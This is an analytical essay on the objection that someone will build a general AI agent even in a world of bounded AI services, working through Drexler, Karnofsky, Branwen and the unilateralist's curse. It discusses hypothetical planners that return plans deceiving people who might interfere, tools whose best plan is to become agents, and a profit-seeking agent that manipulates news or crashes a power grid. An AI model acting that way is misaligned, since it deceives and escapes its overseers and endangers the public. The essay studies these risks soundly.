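# The objection that someone will build a general AI agent anyway in a world of AI services

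## What the objection claims

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, as a model of the form that advanced artificial intelligence could take. Most writing on AI risk at the time was based on a different model, developed at length in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the most capable future AI is a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler argued that people could get the same abilities from a large and growing collection of separate systems, each doing a limited job for a client. A common objection accepts much of this but denies that such services would make anyone safer, because somebody will build the agent anyway, whatever most people do.

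### A translator that only translates

Drexler's standard example of a service is machine translation. Translating a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well requires some understanding of human motives. A future translator might therefore draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering, and outdo every human translator. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that such a system would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and puts out another. Each job has a start and an end. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses on something other than the text in hand is waste.

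In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. The bounds matter because of an older argument about dangerous AI, which holds that almost any goal stretching indefinitely into the future gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help with nearly everything else. Bostrom calls self-preservation and resource gathering convergent instrumental goals. A translator that must finish one page with a fixed amount of computing gains nothing from pursuing them and would be slowed down by it. Shah adds, however, that a bounded system could still pursue such a subgoal if doing so helped before the task ended.

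Skill is separate from boundedness. Drexler calls a system superintelligent-level when it performs a task better than the best humans, whether it is a service or an agent. A superintelligent-level translator, for example, need not learn while it works or be able to do anything besides translate.

A single AI translator is not a general intelligence. Generality comes from the service of developing new services. Drexler says that the C in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) fills the role of the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence). A client describes a need, and development systems interpret the request, propose designs, build a candidate, test it, and monitor it in use. In this sense, building a translator is a bounded task, just as translating is. The finished translator can be a fixed piece of software, while improvements accumulate in shared tools and methods. AI could then do most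 of the research and advance AI technology very fast, without any individual system having to rewrite itself.

### Three systems that people call agents

CAIS does not rule out agents. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars meet this description, and he wants them. He also said that the word has no sharp definition and that systems lie along a spectrum. Whether people's desire for agents counts against CAIS therefore depends on which agents they want. Three cases help distinguish the senses of "agent".

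A coding agent asked to repair one fault in a program reads the files, forms a plan, edits the code and runs the tests, trying again if they fail. It stops when the tests pass or the budget runs out. It is an agent by Drexler's test because nobody approves each step, and it is also a service by Shah's test. This report calls such a system a task-focused agent, meaning an AI system that acts by itself within a bounded task. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a retrospective on his report, Drexler (2023) lists task-focused agents among the components of CAIS.

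The far end of the spectrum is a system whose owner tells it to make as much money as it can, and which can rebuild itself to do so better. No amount of money completes the task, so more time, more computers and more freedom from interference always help. This is close to what Drexler means by an "AGI agent", a single opaque system that develops new capabilities inside itself and pursues goals in the world. He concedes that people may well build open-ended money-maximisers, and that these present particularly difficult problems.

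The hard case lies between those two. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked why someone could not connect a service that makes plans to a service that executes them, and give the pair internet access so that it could call on other services. Each half might satisfy the definition of a service. Shah answered that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent because, as Shah understands him, an AGI agent has been optimised as a whole for one long-term goal. The connected pair has not been trained as a whole, and its goal depends on what the user asks the planner for. It also allows safeguards between planning and execution. A person can read the plan before the executor starts, or check it with a model that predicts what people would approve of.

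Dai was not satisfied and gave a good counterexample. Suppose the user asks for a plan to cure cancer. Dai asked why being a bounded service would stop the planner from returning a plan that deceives people who might interfere. A human reader could reject that plan, but a builder in a hurry would remove the human reader and tune the planner to write directly for the machine. Shah granted that the dangerous subgoals could then appear "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this would be easier to deal with but admitted that he could not really say why. Peter McCluskey, another participant, suggested that Drexler would regard "cure cancer" as too broad a task to hand over. That may be the right reading of Drexler, but it describes what a careful user does, and the objection concerns careless users.

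Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, reached the same problem by a different argument. Somebody has to combine the services to handle new tasks. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) doubted that an overseer service trained to do this would stay bounded, because it would need broad knowledge of the world and very long episodes in which to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how competitive the split version would be.

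What a system does is a better basis for classifying it here than how its makers built it. A general agent is a single AI system with broad abilities that plans and acts over long periods toward open-ended goals. Drexler's AGI agent is a general agent that also modifies itself. By this definition, the wired pair is a service when its user asks for one bounded plan and checks it, but it becomes a general agent when someone gives it an open-ended goal and leaves it running. An argument that nobody needs a self-modifying AGI agent could therefore be sound and still not apply to the system that Dai described.

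### The objection in three premises

With that sense of "agent" held fixed, the objection comes to this:

1. The means premise: someone can build a general agent with the means that a services world provides.
2. The motive premise: at least one actor wants to build one, and nobody stops that actor.
3. The harm premise: the resulting agent can do great harm despite everyone else's services.

If all three hold, a services world still has to deal with a rogue agent, meaning a general agent that acts against the interests of people at large, whether by design or by accident. Harm that people do with services alone is a separate problem. Drexler expects misaligned humans to be the dominant threat, but this neither supports nor weakens the objection.

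Drexler accepts the means premise. Services that can develop any AI system can develop a general agent unless someone constrains them, and Drexler explicitly includes building unaligned AGI agents among the services that the model covers. In 2023 he went further and wrote that, on the services model, such agents might appear "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". It remains unclear when such agents could be built and who could build them. The 2019 report says that AGI agents, unlike CAIS, require conceptual breakthroughs, but Dai could not see why they would if strategic planners were already available as services. McCluskey observed that a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover do not sound like the makings of a dangerous agent. If only a few organisations can use the strongest planners, the means premise is true of them but perhaps of nobody else.

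The motive premise is that someone will want to build a general agent and will not be stopped. Drexler again concedes much of the first part. He expects scientific curiosity and the old dream of AGI to drive some people to try, and he thinks it likely that they will succeed "unless actively prevented". Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Book Review* (2019), took him to assume that someone will do it eventually, "if only for the lulz". Dai suggested that people might also hurry to build an agent because it might let them take over the world before anyone else had prepared. Shah suspected that Drexler would deny this possibility, arguing that the agent would not be much more capable than the services already around it.

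A general agent could also emerge without anyone setting out to build one. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The company no longer needs the executive, and its narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. If the motive premise is to cover such cases, "wants to build" has to include people who want each step that leads to a general agent but don't want the agent itself.

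The key words in the harm premise are "despite everyone else's services". Bostrom's agent confronts a world that has no comparable AI of its own, whereas many others in a services world would have superintelligent-level systems. Whether an agent could do harm there therefore depends mostly on how its capabilities compare with whatever the defenders have by then, rather than on how capable it is in absolute terms.

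The motive premise requires only one actor to build a general agent, and neither of the other two premises requires many to do so. The motive premise can therefore hold even if ordinary companies and ministries, and nearly everyone else, would gain nothing from a general agent. Suppose that a thousand actors have the means and that each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 percent. With twenty such actors, it falls to roughly 10 percent. Real actors do not decide independently, since the same law or scare could influence all of them, so the calculation shows only how heavily the premise depends on the number of capable actors and on the least cautious of them.

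The objection is harder to sustain than it first sounds, however, because the same actor has to satisfy all three premises. It is easy to believe that some hobbyist would build a general agent for fun, but much harder to believe that this agent would overpower the services of states and large companies. A great power could give its agent the resources to be dangerous, but it also has strategic advisers and a good deal to lose. Someone who cites the hobbyist for the motive and the great power for the harm has not yet described one actor who meets all the premises. The word "agent" can cause a similar confusion, because the coding agents that plenty of people want are different systems from the self-modifying money-maximiser that might well be catastrophic.

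### Which premise each reply denies

Drexler's best-known reply is that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services already provide. In making it, he denies the motive premise, specifically the claim that someone will want to build such an agent. He argues that the strongest drives, which are military competition, economic competition and the improvement of human welfare, do not in themselves call for general agents. He does not extend the reply to curiosity. By his own account, then, it reduces the number of likely builders but still leaves some, so he needs a further argument.

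Ngo disputes the reply because he thinks unified agents, once built, will eventually overtake collections of services, since their internal structure is more efficient and they optimise harder for self-improvement. The objection does not need this claim, because an agent with no general superiority could still do great damage. If Ngo is right, though, more people would want general agents and other people's services would be less able to counter them, which supports two of the objection's premises.

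Drexler's other reply is that people could use superintelligent-level services to build security systems in advance, and those systems would contain a rogue agent when one appeared. Drexler can thus reject the harm premise without having to dispute the other two. This is how he can think general agents are likely and still think they need not threaten the stability of the world.

The coordination reply to the motive premise is that some people will want to build a general agent, but governments, companies or both will prevent them. Drexler's phrase "unless actively prevented" allows for this, and Ngo includes in Drexler's view the claim that services would make prevention much easier, through surveillance and better coordination, if the political will existed. Ngo himself thinks nobody should rely on global coordination for this, because it is hard and humans are generally bad at it. Critics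 can also argue that the services model has assumed such restraint all along, so its defenders must show why the restraint would hold. The defence reply may need the same justification. On McCluskey's reading, Drexler's plan depends on relatively responsible organisations developing CAIS well before anyone else develops AI of equal power. McCluskey found that plausible, but also thought it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

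## 2011 to 2018: Why tools might become agents, and why one builder is enough

The claim that somebody will build an agent anyway predates Drexler's report. People first made it against a simpler proposal, that AI should give advice and let humans act on it. Critics of CAIS later reused many arguments from that dispute, though some are weaker against services than they were against advisers.

### Google Maps as a model of advanced AI

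In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed AI risk with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied how to give a superhuman AI safe goals, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky wondered why such an AI would need to act at all. He pictured something like Google Maps and sketched it as a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and picks the action with the best score. Its last line reports that action to the user.

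A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the sketch into a definition. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for a human, including the likely consequences and other options that scored well, while the agent executes the action. A driver who dislikes the route that mapping software suggests can change a setting and ask again, and the software has no reason to trick the driver because it has no goal of getting the car anywhere. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in practically all existing software, so he thought it natural to expect that general AI would be a tool too.

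Karnofsky's definition of a tool is narrower than Drexler's definition of a service. A self-driving car carries out its own decisions, so it is not a tool, but it can still be a service because each trip ends. An argument that people will not accept advice alone can therefore refute Karnofsky's proposal without refuting Drexler's.

Tallinn replied that the last line of the program is easy to change. Someone could connect the predictor to what he called a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries it for the best next action toward a measurable goal and carries out each answer. (In 2023, developers used a similar loop to turn language models into agents.) His example was a master program that queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected that rival groups with such tools would face enormous pressure to cut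 the time each tool spends waiting for a human.

Karnofsky granted that converting a tool into an agent was probably easy, but doubted that anyone would want to do it. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He argued that a greedy owner would ask the tool for superweapons and would not want to release a system that might turn on its owner too.

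The example is out of date, since companies now run cars that plan a route and drive it. The remark about the greedy owner holds up better, and it resembles Drexler's later claim that general agents would add nothing compelling to what services provide. But the remark depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the first reckless person with a strong tool would win outright. If that is right, a world of tools is dangerous before anyone builds an agent.

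By 2012 he had a different answer to the argument that a race for power would produce agents. He wrote that a programmer who launches an agent to get ahead is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would also ignore any theory of safe goals. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He accepted that some people might try, so his answer depended on whether others could stop them.

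*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted this part of his critique for discussion, drew comments that state the objection almost in its present form. One commenter wrote that people will make agent AI once they can, however many safer alternatives exist, and compared it to the atomic bomb. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to leave lasting fallout. But this commenter conceded that such bombs need massive infrastructure and political will, whereas an agent might need only the knowledge of how to make one, once computers are powerful enough. The first commenter added that a planet-destroying weapon offers its builder nothing, while an agent seems to offer a great deal. Together they had identified two factors that determine whether people build a technology, how hard it is to build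 and what the builder gains, but they had no evidence about how hard an agent would be to build.

### A plan whose best step is to build an agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, also replied in 2012. Most of his reply concerns whether a tool's advice would be safe, not whether people would settle for advice alone. He argued that reporting a plan is much harder than it sounds. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation came from searching billions of move sequences. A stronger system might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, but no human could verify how the protein would fold. The user would have to take the plan on trust, so human approval would add little protection.

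Yudkowsky challenged Karnofsky's claim that software normally advises people, arguing that most software acts without their input. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up window, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without involving the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that request their input because those are the ones they see. In other programs, programmers leave people out because human advice costs too much or contributes too little. This weakens Karnofsky's claim, though all the examples are of narrow systems.

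Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose a user asks for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with the available resources, which include money, energy, influence and the AI. Because the AI is clever and possibly able to improve itself, it may be the most useful of these. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan looks. The conversion need not be an explicit part of the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

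The argument requires only a search that ranks plans by how well they work. Despite the title, the tool does not have to want anything. A commenter objected that an instruction such as "do this and stop" prevents a tool from becoming an agent, since an agent with a lasting goal would not stop. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan that creates an agent. Wei Dai later raised the same difficulty for Drexler's bounded planner.

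Two of Armstrong's assumptions may not hold. The first is that the AI is "uniquely effective" among the user's resources, which is natural if there is only one advanced AI. In a services world, the user can already hire thousands of strong systems, and a good plan might simply list which ones to hire. The second is that the ranking leaves out the risk of the conversion or gives it little weight. A careful user would include that risk, but a careless one could end up building a general agent in the way Armstrong describes without ever having decided to.

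### When half the time goes to the reviewer

The writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen continued to revise the essay after 2018, and McCluskey later answered it in defense of AI services. The "want" in the title is shorthand for pressure on the people who build and buy AI. Branwen claims that agents will earn more than tools because they can act without waiting for anyone, and that they will also be more intelligent because a system that chooses its actions learns better.

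The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If one step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*). However large *k* is, this factor never exceeds 1/*h*.

If a decision needs ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of human review, *h* is one half. A computer ten times faster cuts the total from twenty minutes to eleven. An infinitely fast one cuts it to ten, which only doubles output. A rival who drops the review would need just one minute with the computer that is ten times faster.

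| Computing time | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times |

The last column matters most. When the machine is slow, human review halves the output, and a sensible firm may well accept that loss for safety. As the machine improves, the same ten-minute review means losing more and more output. Branwen adds that a firm might then accept an AI worse than the human in many respects, as long as it is faster or cheaper.

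Branwen's main example is high-frequency trading. If a human accounted for half the delay in each decision, faster software could never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. That limit would be crippling in this business, so firms keep people out of these decisions. When a fault struck the trading firm Knight Capital, people struggled to find the problem and intervene before the losses mounted.

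In chess the human became a source of error as well as delay. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. By the early 2000s players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the machine and won by choosing well among its suggestions. Around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human's job then shrank largely to preparing openings in advance.

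Neither case generalises as far as Branwen wants. Amdahl's ceiling applies when decisions come one after another and each must wait for a person. A company that approves a thousand independent insurance claims can hire more reviewers or review a sample. A ten-minute check of a plan for a drug trial adds almost nothing to the years the trial takes. Chess has exact rules and an undisputed result, and a lost game harms nobody, so players could easily and safely find out when the human had stopped helping. A government that delegates its foreign policy would have no such test of whether its officials still helped.

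Even where the argument succeeds, it mostly shows that people want systems that act without approval. A chess program that plays on its own still stops at checkmate, so it is a task-focused agent and qualifies as a service. Branwen's remark that traders do not want advice but "a money pump spitting cash at us" comes closer to describing a general agent. But a trading program pursues the open-ended goal of profit with limited means, in markets its owner has chosen and with capital its owner supplies. The objection requires a reason to build a system that pursues profit by any means it can devise, and speed alone does not provide one.

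### How acting improves learning

Yudkowsky had argued before 2012 that an AI which only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. Branwen grounds this idea in machine learning. A system that can choose what to look at next focuses on the data it will learn most from, while a passive learner takes whatever data it receives.

A toy problem shows how large the difference can be. Suppose points on a line between 0 and 1 are blue below some unknown boundary and red above it, and a learner must locate the boundary to within a thousandth. It needs to see the colours of about a thousand points if they are random, but only ten if it can choose them. It asks about the middle point, then about the middle of the half that must contain the boundary, and so on, and halving the interval ten times divides it by 1,024.

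Branwen finds such choices at every level of a modern AI system. An attention mechanism chooses which parts of an input to concentrate on. Other methods choose how long to compute, which examples to train on, or how to design the next network. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees the result and adjusts will learn to grip. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. Self-play then raised it from professional level to better than any human, partly because it met positions that had never occurred in the human games on record.

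These gains are real, but "agency" covers very different things here. A translation program that chooses which part of a sentence to attend to does not gain any ability to act in the world. AlphaGo learned by acting, but the finished program only plays Go. Developers in a services world can use every technique on Branwen's list to build their services. The learning argument counts against CAIS only where the useful experience comes from long, unrestricted action in the real world, as it might for a system that runs a company. Branwen also admits that agent AIs are harder to implement, can need much more computing to train, and need data to learn how to use their extra flexibility. Branwen still claims that they end up better, and that the gap probably grows as computers and datasets do.

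### The proof that an agent can match any tool

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent always matches or exceeds a tool. An agent can restrict itself to communicating, so the tool's possible behaviours are a subset of the agent's, and the agent's best option is never worse than the tool's. Where actions do not help, the agent does as well as the tool, and where they help, it does better.

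The reasoning is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. In practice, developers have to find good behaviour by training, which is harder for an agent because it has a larger set of possible behaviours to search. Branwen acknowledges this when he states the proof, which assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to refrain from acting. A Go program can generate that data by playing itself millions of times, but a company that makes one large acquisition every few years has only a handful of cases, and an agent trained on them could easily do worse than a tool.

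The proof also assumes that an agent gains more value from exploration than it loses. Suppose an agent must waste 100 units of value on experiments to do each later job 1 unit better. It makes up that loss at the hundredth job, so a client with ten jobs is better off with the tool.

Risk makes a bigger difference. Suppose a tool earns 100 per job, and an agent earns 105 except in one job out of a thousand, when it causes a loss of 10,000. The agent then averages about 95, so the tool is better. An ideal agent would foresee the bad case and hold back, but the buyer is choosing between actual systems. If other people bear the loss, however, the owner still averages almost 105 and chooses the agent. This is why most users might prefer tools while a few, who expect others to pay for accidents, prefer agents.

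Another gap in the subset argument is that, in practice, the alternative to an agent is a tool together with a person who acts on its advice. That pair can, in principle, take any action the agent could, so the argument no longer shows that either is better. The person is still slower, costs more and makes mistakes, so the comparison again depends on Amdahl's law and the particular task. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue everywhere, and some people to choose them simply because preferences differ.

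### The most optimistic of ten

That last expectation does not depend on agents being better on average. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model how it can come true even when every potential builder means well. They consider a group in which any member can act alone and the action affects everyone. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

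In the model, the action has a true but unknown value *V* for the common good. Each actor forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, so the estimates are right on average. But the action happens if even one actor takes it, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group.

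Suppose that switching on a general agent is worth −1, and that actors' errors in estimating this value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, so each actor has about a 16 percent chance of going ahead and an 84 percent chance of refraining. The chance that ten actors all refrain is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18 percent, which leaves an 82 percent chance that at least one acts. That chance is about half with four actors and 97 percent with twenty, even though none of them is greedy, malicious or unusually careless.

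The harm an action does matters as much as the number of actors. If the action's value is −3 and the errors stay the same, the chance that any of ten actors goes ahead is only about 1.3 percent, because hardly anybody makes so large a mistake. But if the errors are also three times as large, the chance returns to 82 percent, because only the ratio of the harm to the spread of opinion counts. The curse is therefore worst for actions whose consequences informed people judge very differently. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that opinions about rare disasters diverge in this way, because there are few data and people's conclusions come mostly from their own models.

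Selfish motives make matters worse. If each of the ten expects a private benefit worth half a unit, from profit, fame or the pleasure of finding out, each goes ahead with a probability of 31 percent. The chance that at least one does so rises to more than 97 percent.

### What lowers the odds

These figures depend heavily on the actors' errors being independent. If all the actors read the same research and make exactly the same error, they all act or all refrain, and the chance that at least one acts stays at 16 percent however many there are. If ten actors' errors are partly shared, with a correlation of one half, the chance is a little over 50 percent.

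Sharing information helps most when the errors are independent. If the ten pool their estimates and follow the average, the errors largely cancel, and the chance of a mistake drops from 82 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A majority vote does nearly as well, with about a 0.2 percent chance that the six or more people needed to approve the action would misjudge it. Both remedies require everyone to take part and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a nation that joins a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They also note that the curse can work in reverse when an agreement needs every party's consent, because one mistaken refusal is enough to block it.

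Actors who cannot communicate can still allow for the curse by demanding a margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for a case in which the action's true value is uncertain, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1. The margin is needed because an actor's choice makes a difference only if everyone else has refrained, and their restraint is evidence that the action is bad. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* develops this reasoning with a model from the theory of juries and applies it to the decision to publish a possibly dangerous paper. If fifteen scientists each judge correctly three times out of four and follow their own judgment, somebody will publish a harmful paper almost 99 percent of the time. If they all reason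 strategically, a scientist who thinks the paper is good publishes it with a probability of only 15 percent, and the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper falls to about 43 percent.

Deterrence can impose a similar margin on people who would not choose one themselves. In the original example, if each actor expects a penalty of 1 unit for acting, nobody acts unless their estimate is above 1. Each of the ten then has a 2.3 percent chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is about 21 percent. But deterrence works only if the actor believes in the penalty and minds it, so it does little against a person who expects to stay hidden or a government that expects to win.

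The chance that someone builds an agent is lower if fewer actors are able to. If only three of the ten can, it falls from 82 to 40 percent. Differences in judgment can raise it again. With nine careful actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that at least one acts is 19 percent. Adding one careless actor whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 44 percent.

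Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks society often manages the problem without anyone calculating it. Many cities could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he finds it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. A chemist who sends a doubtful molecule on for testing does little harm, because later trials are designed to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters where such protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

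History gives a reason not to suppress every lone initiative. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and it is not clear that a rule of deference would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, argues from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were often too deferential. Neither point settles how to treat an action that might be irreversible.

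The model's most doubtful assumption, when applied to the objection, is that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Rabbits multiply no matter who releases them, and sulphates cool the planet whichever country sprays them, but the harm from a general agent may depend heavily on who builds it. The model therefore supports the objection's motive premise but not its harm premise.

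## 2019 to 2022: The reply that general agents would offer no advantage

The more actors expect to gain from a general agent, the more likely one of them is to build it. Drexler's best-known reply is that few would gain. In his 2019 report, he argues that an actor who can already get any result from a service has no compelling practical reason to take on a harder and riskier project to get the same result from an agent.

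### Getting the result without the agent

Drexler responds to two beliefs about why AGI agents might be unavoidable. The first is that AI that improves itself will become an agent along the way. He replies that separate development systems can do the improving. The second is that agents would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. In response, he lists tasks people want AI to do in practice, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient and proving a theorem. None of these tasks needs every ability at once. An economy as a whole does need a way to add abilities as new demands come up, and development services provide one.

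Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. In a world of AI services, a development service builds a scheduler, tests it and hands it over. An AGI agent given the same request would learn scheduling internally, and would then be both the developer and the product. Either way, something has to work out how to schedule operations. Drexler objects that the agent model puts this work inside the agent and leaves it unexplained, so the agent looks simpler than the services even though it has to do at least as much. He finds it hard to see what anyone would gain by combining so many functions in one system.

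He also makes the stronger claim that anyone who thinks an agent could offer something beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. His reason is that CAIS includes the service of developing and coordinating other services. The claim follows from the definition of CAIS, but it doesn't show that agents would have no advantage. Services that could cover every task might still do some of them slowly, expensively or badly, and buyers would care about that when comparing them with an agent.

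### Why separate parts might work better

Drexler's case for the quality of services starts from how people organise work. A company that builds a chemical plant needs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can train at the same time because each field depends little on the others, and whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what each one knows. A single system that did all of this would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

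Parts can also carry knowledge from one setting to another. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a car that learns about people only by driving may never learn to expect it. A car that draws on a separate, widely trained model of human behaviour would be better prepared. Similarly, a system for exploring theoretical physics might struggle to discover mathematics that a specialised mathematical system could supply.

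The main alternative to this approach is end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of assembling it from separately specified parts. By 2019 it had produced impressive advances in game playing, simulated walking and the design of neural networks. Drexler accepts these results but asks what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research together. The tasks have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, and researchers at the time were finding it hard to transfer learning even between similar games. He expected developers to use end-to-end training to make good components.

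He also claims that separate components are easier to test. If a model predicts what people would approve of, developers can test it in many settings before building it into a product. The same ability would be harder to judge inside an agent with its own goals, because the agent might have a reason to mislead its testers. Developers can also have independent systems propose rival designs and criticize each other's proposals. They can limit a component's size, the information it receives and what it retains between tasks.

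These are real advantages for a buyer who will have to pay for failures. One of Drexler's examples, however, supports his critics' case as much as his own. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and this design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Drexler rightly takes this as evidence that division of labour helps even in a task that looks indivisible. But the networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles, and Drexler calls the resulting specialities peculiar. The owner of such a system gets the efficiency of specialists, but not parts that a person could name and test one by one.

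### Leaders who choose from a menu

An agent might still appeal to someone who wants AI to make decisions, and to make them faster than a rival does. Drexler concedes this where speed is critical. He says competition will push people to let AI control defensive missiles and financial trades. The second example covers the trading firms in Branwen's argument about the disadvantage of waiting for a human.

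Drexler thinks strategy is different, because people can deliberate slowly about a plan that contains fast responses. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, each with its costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to a person. In a hurry, a leader could scan the list and make "a quick, gut choice". For emergencies that nobody foresaw, the leader could approve in advance a strategy that leaves the systems a lot of freedom. Handing over strategy to AI systems altogether would then add risk in return for benefits that he calls "ultimately slight".

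For example, suppose a president accepts an AI adviser's first suggestion nineteen times out of twenty. Letting the AI make all twenty decisions would change only one of them. The president could gain only from a better decision in that one case, but would run the risk of an AI with bad aims in all twenty.

How much control the president keeps in the meantime depends on who writes the options. Drexler admits elsewhere in the report that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". A leader who has a minute to choose among four plans, all written by such a system, has little real control. This narrows the practical difference between taking advice and giving up control, though it doesn't make the adviser a general agent.

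### What Drexler grants

People on both sides tend to overstate Drexler's reply. He claims only that military, economic and humanitarian drives do not "in themselves" call for AGI agents, and he accepts that curiosity and old ambitions will lead some people to work on them. He describes those three drives as more powerful than curiosity, but he does not say that curiosity is too weak to produce an agent.

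He predicts that somebody will build AGI "unless actively prevented", partly because he says the services themselves would lower the barriers to it. He also writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", and suggests thinking of AGI as a possible branch off the path of AI services. A developer could therefore move from services to an AGI agent in small steps, each of which looks like one more improvement to a service.

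In another passage, Drexler describes a system that someone might build out of greed rather than curiosity. It is built around reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour according to a score. Its owner gives it access to the internet, including other AI services, and scores it by the net flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to win the bet. Drexler calls the example "unpleasantly realistic". Even if economic competition doesn't require anyone to build such a system, it evidently might tempt someone.

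In a discussion of medical research, Drexler writes that if safety need not slow development much, unsafe development is best viewed as "a bad-actor risk". His reply therefore removes most of the respectable reasons for building a general agent, though people might still build one out of curiosity or for disreputable reasons. Most of his critics thought it didn't remove even those respectable reasons.

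### Would a unified system win?

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo, like Drexler, expected services to be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. A service might, for example, learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding the law as they do. But he thought that after this stage the designers of services would face a dilemma, because strong services would be hard to make safe individually and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

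Ngo used writing his own comments as an example of why combining services is hard. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind, and kept revising, an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and reading. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He didn't object to an AI made of modules, but he argued that developers would lose too much performance if people had to specify, or even understand, what each module did and how it connected to the rest, because nobody knows what the best structures for thinking look like. He also argued that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the brain is a service and a person is a combination of services.

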